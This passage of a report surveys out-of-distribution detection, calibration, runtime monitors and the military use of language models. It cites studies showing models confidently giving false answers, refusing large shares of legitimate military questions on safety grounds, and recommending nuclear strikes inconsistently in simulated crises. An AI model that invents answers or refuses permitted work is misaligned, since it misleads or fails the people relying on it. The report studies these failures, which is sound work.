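Both distances fail when an unfamiliar object has the same features as a familiar one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded features that separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at picking out the dogs.

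An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately on the same task. Where M models each give probabilities for input x, their disagreement is:

- disagreement = H(average of the M sets of probabilities) − average of the M values of H
- H(p) = −(the sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ over all labels i)

H is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. If one model gives "truck" 100% and another gives "tank" 100%, each has zero entropy but their average is 50–50, so disagreement is log 2, or about 0.69. If both give 50–50, disagreement is zero. The score therefore separates pictures that are ambiguous to every model from pictures whose label depends on chance differences in training. But the models learn from the same data, so if they all learned to recognise tanks by the sand, they will agree that a truck in the desert is a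 tank. Running M models also takes about M times the computing. Hodge and colleagues judge the usual approximations of this kind acceptable for testing but insufficient for most safety-critical operational use.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that the whole approach measures the wrong thing. A classifier's outputs show whether the label is uncertain or the features are unusual, not whether the input comes from a different source. To support this, they trained a simple "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real detector has. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two in the harder sets, so no formula applied to those features could either. When they kept only the most useful features, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image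 were poor for another. The argument is convincing for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, but detectors work rather well on inputs that are very different, as the radar study below shows.

### How good current detectors are

Researchers mostly report two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for Li and colleagues' dogs was 0.537. The other figure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so lower is better. "False positive" here means an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts. Safety engineers, including Hodge and colleagues, often use the same term for a false alarm, so it helps to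 check which meaning a source uses.

On easy pairs the results look excellent. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it with pictures of clothing, and got an AUROC of 0.97. Results are much worse for what researchers call near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives these averages for two such sets of small photographs:

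| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.8% | 0.803 |
| Energy | 55.6% | 0.809 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.5% | 0.587 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 0.802 |

The relative version subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, which removes much of the variation unrelated to class. The 2016 baseline performs about as well as any other method in the table.

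Larger models haven't solved the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs that the makers of ImageNet, a standard image collection, mislabelled, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. None of ImageNet's thousand labels fits these pictures. The researchers combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the pictures. Models that match images to text accepted at least 51%. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance came first for six of the eight classifiers, so its poor result in the table doesn't hold for every network.

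A classifier's high confidence is weak evidence that an input is familiar. On a benchmark of aircraft pictures, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) counted 388 unknown aircraft that softmax scoring had accepted with high confidence. The paper's method rejected 375 of them, but it helped less on other image sets.

Some published results overstate how well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes benchmarks that label one of the trained classes "unfamiliar", so the detector has already used examples of it. Results also depend on how the threshold is chosen. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which covers identifying radio transmitters by their signals, distinguishes a threshold that researchers pick using familiar test data from one they fix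 beforehand. Only the second resembles real use. If a new receiver shifts every detector score, a threshold set to pass 95% of familiar signals may no longer pass close to that share.

Retraining can also weaken a detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tested models that learned a set of bird species in successive batches. The energy score wrongly accepted 59.7% of unfamiliar images with five batches and 76.9% with twenty. For maximum softmax probability, the rate rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. A team that releases a new model every week would need to retest the detector each time.

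### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone sends back 10,000 images, 100 of which show something unfamiliar. Its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- real alarms = 95% × 100 = 95
- false alarms = 5% × 9,900 = 495
- total alarms = 95 + 495 = 590
- share of alarms that are real = 95 / 590, or about 16%

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. It raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about five alarms in six are false. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because familiar images are so much more common. If 1,000 of the images were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 950 real alarms and 450 false ones, and 68% of its alarms would be real. A detector that gives mostly false alarms over well-known ground could therefore be useful in the first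 week somewhere new. In the original example, an image that raises no alarm is very likely to be familiar, since only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged images are unfamiliar.

This imaginary detector has an FPR95 of 5%, far better than the benchmarks above. If its FPR95 were 64.4%, as in Rozumnyi and colleagues, it would catch about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar images and miss the other 64. It would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be real.

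### Calibration and why shift breaks it

Many systems show the operator a confidence score and leave the threshold to them. This helps only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check, testers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error combines the gaps:

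- ECE = the sum, over all groups, of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Neural networks often start out overconfident. Valdenegro-Toro attributes this partly to all-or-nothing training labels. A picture of a truck is labelled 100% truck and 0% everything else, so the model never trains towards an answer in between.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier's confidence, divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With truck and tank logits of 4 and 0, the confidence in "truck" is 98%. With T = 2, it falls to 88%. Scaling doesn't change which label scores highest. Developers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled images.

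That last step is weak because those images come from the old conditions. Suppose the model is right on 88% of such images, so the corrected score is accurate, and then a new camera cuts accuracy to 25%. The formula doesn't take accuracy into account, so if the logits stay at 4 and 0, the display still shows 88%. The overconfident program in the 2021 Air Force test showed a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Valdenegro-Toro repeated a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues that corrupted test images by increasing amounts. Calibration error rose with the corruption for every method, but rose least for ensembles.

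### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels with a guarantee attached. It works with any classifier. For a 90% guarantee, developers proceed as follows:

- They set aside, say, 99 labelled images that the model didn't train on.
- For each image they compute 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct label), so that a large value means a bad miss.
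- They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as a cut-off, q. In general, for n images and a permitted error rate α, they take the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
- For a new image, the system returns every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the system returns every label with a probability of 0.3 or more. For a picture with "truck" at 0.55, "tank" at 0.40 and "bus" at 0.05, it returns the set {truck, tank}. Over many uses, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

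The proof assumes that the new image and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 100, so it falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Pictures taken in fog, for example, will tend to rank near the bottom, and the share of sets that contain the correct label can fall to any level without warning.

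Even without shift, the guarantee applies only on average. Like the 90% accuracy figure in the earlier weather example, it can hold overall while every set produced for a foggy input lacks the right label. If the classifier has no label for an object, no set can contain the right one. An empty set, or one containing nearly every label, may indicate a problem, but neither is guaranteed to appear when there is one.

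### The Navy and Air Force radar study

Detection would be most valuable if it could also replace a test of accuracy. Nobody labels images during a mission, so a commander can't measure how often the classifier is right, but software can count how many images it flags as unfamiliar. In November 2025, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from the US Navy and Air Force and the contractor Dynetics, reported a test of this idea in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They used synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture from echoes as the radar moves, and works at night and through cloud.

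The researchers used MSTAR, a public set of real radar images of military vehicles, and SAMPLE, which pairs ten of its vehicle classes with careful simulations. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-20, on 806 simulated images, varying only the random starting values. They added heavy random noise to the images during training because, in a preliminary test, networks trained without it classified only 11–26% of real images correctly. With the best noise level, the networks classified 73–92% correctly.

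The detector used nearest-neighbour distance on the network's 256 features. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of a reference set of noisy simulated images, and tried k at 1, 10 and 100, with similar results. They then picked four networks that ranged from the worst to the best on real images and ran them on six sets. With k at 1, the four gave these ranges:

| Test images | Number | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
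|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real, from a similar angle (about 13–18° up) | 1,345 | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, from about 30° up | 114 | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |
| Grey photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | no correct label exists |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | no correct label exists |

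The detector's flags did not track classification accuracy. It flagged the clean simulated images (second row) more often than the real ones (third row), presumably because the networks had trained on noisy pictures, yet the networks classified the simulated images better. Among the 30-degree images, the network with the most flags (95.6%) was also the most accurate (80.7%).

The researchers also checked whether, across all 50 networks, those with fewer flags were more accurate. They found a significant correlation only for the real images from a similar angle, where the flag rate accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy between networks (r = 0.36). For the 30-degree images, r was 0.02. Rainey and colleagues concluded that their detector is not a good proxy for whether a model can do its task.

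That conclusion is sound, but the flags had some value. On real images from a similar angle, all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. The best network made 172 errors on the 1,345 images. Discarding its 432 flagged images would have removed about 96 of those errors, more than half, but also 336 correct answers. On the clean simulated images, the same policy would have discarded about 1,135 correct answers to avoid 83 errors, and nobody could tell from the flags alone which of the two situations they were in.

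The study covers one detector and one kind of network, and its 30-degree set is small, with only two vehicle classes. The researchers also used some of the real images to choose the noise level, so those images weren't a fully independent test of accuracy. Even with these limitations, the proxy would need strong evidence in its favor before anyone relied on it in the field, because it failed on a well-understood public dataset.

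### Other radar results

A year later, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that a network can often identify the vehicle in an MSTAR image from the ground alone. A modern network scored 99.1% on the full images. When Shaya blacked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, a network trained on the masked images still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that a distance between features may partly measure whether the ground is familiar, rather than whether the vehicle is.

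The same happened on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 civilian vehicle types. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in new scenes. When the network trained and ran on the vehicle alone, accuracy in new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading it. Viewing angle mattered as much. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

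Shaya's most relevant test imitates a reference library with gaps. Thirty vehicle types had training images at the test angle, while ten had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5% of them as one of the other thirty types, apparently because it had learned to associate the test angle with those thirty. Shaya calls these errors confident but reports no confidence scores and ran no detector, so it is unknown whether a detector would have caught them.

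A simpler check, which doesn't need access to the network's features, may help in this case. The radar operator's system already records the viewing angle, so software can compute the difference between that angle and the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the picture to an analyst when the difference is large.

Researchers have studied unfamiliar inputs less in radar images than in photographs. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, found that detection in remote sensing had received relatively little attention. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) warns that classic datasets such as MSTAR are small and cover a narrow range of conditions, which may limit what they show about real use. *GEPC* (2026) uses out-of-distribution detection to find targets. It treats empty sea as familiar and any patch with a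 ship in it as unfamiliar, so an alarm indicates a possible ship.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Shaya's angle check and the nearest-neighbour detector are both runtime monitors, components that watch a system in use, but they watch different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they examine:

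- An operating-domain monitor checks conditions such as position, speed or weather against the stated limits, often with simple rules and separate sensors.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input itself with the training data, before the model processes it.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's features or outputs.

Under this scheme, all the scores described above belong to the last group, since they depend on the model as well as on the input. This distinction matters because unusual features may come from an unusual image or from an ordinary one that the model has processed incorrectly.

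Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and tilt, the second checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, and the third compared the model's logits with those from correct detections. On 2,212 simulated images, the model made an error in 20.2%. Their results work out as follows:

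| Monitor | Images rejected | Model's errors caught | Rejected images that had an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

The monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but rejecting the same share of images (40.8%) at random would have caught about 41%. The out-of-distribution monitor on its own was hardly better than chance on these ordinary images. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

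The results were different for damaged images. Under the strongest random noise, the model failed on 81.6% of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every one, while the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. But the out-of-distribution monitor also rejected almost every image under the mildest noise, when the model was still right on 68% of them. Its simple measurements detected the noise but not whether it caused the model to make errors.

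Hodge and colleagues want monitors to also track groups of inputs over time, to catch changes in the mix. One measure they describe is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If software marked each image in the weather example as clear or foggy, the distance between the test data (90% clear) and the field data (40% clear) would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is easy to detect in a batch of a few hundred images.

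### Detectors as safety evidence

Hodge and colleagues make the fullest case for using detectors to show that a system is safe. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument holds only under the conditions it assumes, so something has to check whether the system has left them.

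Developers can use detectors at each stage, from specification to operation. The specification can set a measurable target, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate, rather than ask for "a robust detector", which can't be tested. During data preparation, detectors can help developers find gaps and mislabelled examples. During testing, the release criteria can include the number of flags and their accuracy. In operation, an alarm can call in a person, start a fallback or prompt retraining.

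The radar study supports some of this. If a detector flagged every household photograph and every image of pure noise, that would be good evidence that a system can recognise grossly wrong inputs, such as those from a broken sensor. Developers would also have learned from the high flag rate at 30 degrees that their training images didn't cover that angle.

The number of flags is a poor criterion for releasing a network. On the real images from a similar angle, one of the four networks had 15.8% of the images flagged and classified 81.1% correctly, while another had 32.1% flagged and classified 87.2% correctly. A buyer who preferred fewer flags would have chosen the less accurate of the two. The flags on the clean simulated images would have seemed to justify rejecting all four networks, although each classified more than 90% of those images correctly.

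Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "unfamiliar" as another word for "unsafe". They give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may set off its detector for unfamiliar inputs but has no bearing on collisions. They want detectors to ignore such differences, and list this as a problem for future research. They also warn that a component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

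A detector can provide evidence, within its measured error rates, that inputs still resemble the training data. Checking that the model is still accurate requires labelled examples from the new conditions. Flags can help testers choose these examples, but the sample has to include unflagged images too. In the radar study, the most accurate network got about 76 of the unflagged real images wrong, and a team that reviewed only the flagged ones would have missed all of those errors.

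## Unfamiliar questions put to language models

A detector needs the training data, or at least features computed from them, to judge whether an image is unfamiliar. Language models are trained on a large share of the public web, and the companies that sell them mostly don't publish what else they used. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether a model saw a particular fact during training. Comparing the question with the training text wouldn't help much either. "What load can the bridge on Route 9 carry?" is ordinary English on an ordinary subject, so it would probably count as familiar by a distance score, even if the training text doesn't include that bridge's load limit.

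The model will probably still produce a number. It learns from thousands of training sentences about bridges that the answer to such a question is a figure followed by "tonnes", and it learns this pattern far more easily than the limit of one minor bridge. Unlike a classifier with two labels, a language model can also write "I don't know", but it is difficult to get it to do so on the right questions.

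### What makes a question unfamiliar

A question can be beyond a model's training for several reasons:

- **Missing facts.** The training text never gave the fact, or gave it so rarely that the model didn't learn it.
- **Later events.** Something changed after the developers collected the text, so the model names a commander who has since left.
- **Classified or local procedures.** The model learned the general army procedure for requesting a medical evacuation, but this brigade uses a different form and radio channel.
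- **New tasks.** An officer pastes in three sensor logs in a format nobody has used before and asks for a single timeline. All the facts are in the prompt, but the model's way of combining them may not work.

Local procedures are probably the riskiest of these, because the general answer is correct in some places and looks right to a newcomer. The question itself can also be faulty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing when models decline to answer, includes questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary details. Extra documents can supply a missing fact, but they won't show which bridge a user means by "the bridge" when there are four.

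### Language models in US military use

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose service, in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff can use the military version of ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Oliverio (2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*).

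Use of GenAI.mil has spread quickly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million users in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by early July. About 3 million military and civilian staff have access, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

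Language models have also supported combat operations. Court filings in June 2026 showed that a government version of Grok ran inside the Maven Smart System during the operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That figure doesn't separate the language model's contribution from that of the rest of Maven, and summarising reports is very different from suggesting targets. Anthropic's Claude also ran on secure military servers until a dispute over its use ended the company's contract.

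Little is publicly known about how these systems respond to questions they can't answer. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil after months of security testing, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. But security testing usually checks for leaks and intrusions, so a system could pass it and still invent bridge limits. The closest evidence comes from tests of the commercial models, but it is imperfect. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by CSIS and Scale AI, that a deployed system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently.

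### How often current models give false answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, in which a model may answer or decline. It reports two figures besides accuracy:

- hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
- net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

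The hallucination rate is therefore the share of false answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The 2025 rows below come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a question set from October 2026. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
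|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

This is a large improvement, and larger than the table shows, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. But most of the gain came from more correct answers. When Fable 5.2 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate on the benchmark. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

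Military units will often ask a model about things outside the public record, where its hallucination rate matters more than its accuracy. If a model can correctly answer only 20 of every 100 questions from a brigade's staff, it would give false answers to about 46 of the other 80 with a hallucination rate of 57%, and to about 3 with a rate of 4%. This assumes that hallucination rates measured on general knowledge also apply to questions about brigade business, which may not be true.

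### Retrieving documents and citing them

The usual remedy for missing facts and local procedures is to give the model the relevant documents along with the question:

- Software splits the unit's manuals and orders into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
- It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
- It adds those passages to the question and instructs the model to answer from them and cite each one.

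New orders take effect as soon as somebody adds them to the library, with no retraining. But somebody has to remove the old orders and control who can see what, and the longer inputs take more computing. A library on an unclassified network can't hold secret procedures, so a model there can't answer questions about them.

The search returns the closest passages whether or not they contain the answer. If the library has no survey of the Route 9 bridge, the search may return one for the Route 7 bridge, and the model may give the wrong limit while citing a genuine document. The citation helps a reader catch the error only if they open the document and notice the road number.

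Developers can tell the model to decline when the passages don't support an answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tried this on a 50-item test with older OpenAI models. GPT-4o gave no false answers, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave false answers 6% of the time and had trouble with conflicting evidence, which is likely in any library that contains both last year's orders and this year's. Because the test was small and the models are old, these results are weak evidence about current rates.

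### Sampling several answers

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Earlier research found that inconsistent answers can be a sign of false ones, as Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) note in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Software can therefore ask a question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model can check. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure also used for ensembles of classifiers.

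Suppose ten answers about the Route 9 bridge fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Number of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60 tonnes | 3 | 0.3 |
| 25 tonnes | 2 | 0.2 |

- disagreement = −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 1.03

With natural logarithms, the score for ten answers ranges from 0 to log 10, or about 2.30. With a threshold of 0.4, the software would withhold this answer but accept one that scored 0.33 because nine of the ten samples agreed. The software must group answers by meaning, because if it compared exact wording, it would treat "40 tonnes" and "a maximum of forty metric tons" as different answers and raise a false alarm.

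Like an ensemble, this method multiplies the computation needed and misses errors that all the answers share. If dozens of websites repeat a limit of 40 tonnes from before the bridge was damaged, all ten answers may be 40 tonnes and the method will find no disagreement. The method also raises false alarms on open-ended questions, because ten sensible plans for crossing a river can differ.

Answers also vary with the wording of the question. Shrivastava and colleagues found that, for most of the five models they studied, rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than random sampling did. Sampling a single phrasing ten times may therefore make an answer look more stable than it is.

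### Asking for confidence and training a model to abstain

It is much cheaper to ask the model how confident it is. But the model generates the figure in the same way as the rest of its text, so testers still have to check its calibration, using questions like those it will get in use. A model can also express doubt without acting on it. In a simulated nuclear crisis that Payne (2026) describes in *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. (The reasons a model gives for its answers raise a similar problem.)

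Developers can instead train a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. How often it should decline depends on the cost of an error. Suppose training gives the model 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right:

- expected score for answering = p − c × (1 − p)
- answering is worthwhile when p > c / (1 + c)

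When c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, is 0, as in an ordinary exam, guessing always improves the expected score. The Artificial Analysis net score sets c at 1, so answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. An engineer who considers a false bridge limit nine times as bad as a correct one is good would want answers only above 90%. A commercial model makes the same trade-off between answering and abstaining for all its users, but an engineer officer may want a stricter one than a clerk drafting a newsletter.

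*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, illustrates the trade-off between declining questions and answering them falsely. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama declined about 31% and answered 30% falsely, while Gemma declined under 3% and answered nearly 59% falsely. Llama is clearly the safer of the two, but models can also be too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions.

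Other training can undo the effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't fix the problem, and they concluded that making models larger helped little. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% suggests that developers have since found other ways to get a model to decline to answer, at least for factual recall, but the figure doesn't measure how the model handles false premises or vague questions.

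### Passing the question to a person

A system can send questions that it declines to someone who might know the answer. This takes up experts' time and makes the user wait, and it works only if the expert has better information than the model. For example, an engineer with the survey of a bridge can settle a question about it, but another staff officer with the same chatbot can't.

Of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 answered 79 correctly, about 12 wrongly, and about 9 only partly or not at all. Referring those 9 to a person would still leave the user with the 12 wrong answers, which nothing has flagged. Checking for disagreement could catch some of the 12, but it would also send a person some of the 79 correct answers.

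### Tests on military questions

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Each question had three options, none of them "don't know", and refusals counted as failures. A model that knew 93% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also score about 95%. The questions come from official documents that are mostly public and were probably in the training text. The results therefore show that the models had learned published doctrine fairly well, but not how they would respond to a question about one mission's classified rules.

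EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models, tested 31 public models and three military ones in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). It separated refusals on safety grounds from cases in which the model said it lacked the information. One of its question sets has 1,047 questions that another model wrote, many of them unanswerable because they contain invented terms or leave out essential details. For example, one asks about "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier.

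On that set, no model cited a lack of information in more than 12.4% of its responses. DeepSeek R1 answered 67.1% of the questions and cited a lack of information on 1.6%. EdgeRunner Medium, one of the company's own models, answered 67.5% and cited a lack of information on 2.2%. These figures suggest that the models often answered unanswerable questions, but they can't show how often. The paper doesn't give the share of unanswerable questions, and its software examined a response more closely only if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". The software would normally have counted "Which carrier do you mean?" as an answer, even though it was the best possible response.

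Many models refused on safety grounds instead. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote and chose partly because models were likely to refuse them. A soldier can't tell from such a refusal whether the model could have answered, so it is a poor substitute for "I don't know". In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the same model almost never declined to choose among courses of action that included nuclear strikes. Refusals appear to depend more on a question's subject and format than on whether the model has an answer.

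### Advice in simulated crises

Wargames put models in situations for which no correct answer exists. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

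Shrivastava and colleagues used a version of the same crisis but let models write their own advice. They collected 20 responses per simulation and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). On the same scale, replacing words with synonyms in ordinary text gave an average of 0.08, and changing the text's meaning gave 0.37. All five models scored above 0.25, the researchers' threshold for a real difference in meaning. These models are now long out of date, but newer ones are still inconsistent.

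Jensen and colleagues provide the largest recent test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. A selection of the results shows how often the five answers to the same prompt agreed:

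| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

For about a quarter of the prompts, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its five runs but not in others. An officer who asked once would get one recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that other runs had answered differently. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its escalation answers.

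The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. It averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and had smaller effects or none on the other models.

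The fixed options may have distorted some answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control responses proposed cooperating on certain conditions. An officer using a chatbot could get a conditional answer like this, but the main test didn't allow it.

Payne reports much more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns, choosing actions from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of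 the difference. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Games in Payne's tournament lasted roughly 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in about 28% of games of that length, which is still far below 64%. Payne's models also faced opponents that kept escalating, in a game that one side had to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time. Neither study gave the same choices to human officers, so neither shows whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise.

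## What the machine does after it detects a problem

A language model can usually decline a question without leaving the officer worse off, but an aircraft can't just stop flying, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when a monitor raises an alarm. Hodge and colleagues treat this as part of deploying a system. For each alert, developers specify an immediate action, a way to assess the effect, and steps to fix the cause.

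### The possible responses

The first four responses below run roughly from the least to the most disruptive. The last one works alongside any of the others.

- The system carries on and displays a warning, which helps only if somebody is watching and still has time to act.
- It abstains, which means withholding an answer or action because its uncertainty is too high.
- It switches to a simpler controller, for example one that only holds height and heading.
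- It stops, lands or returns to base.
- It calls an operator, and does something safe while it waits.

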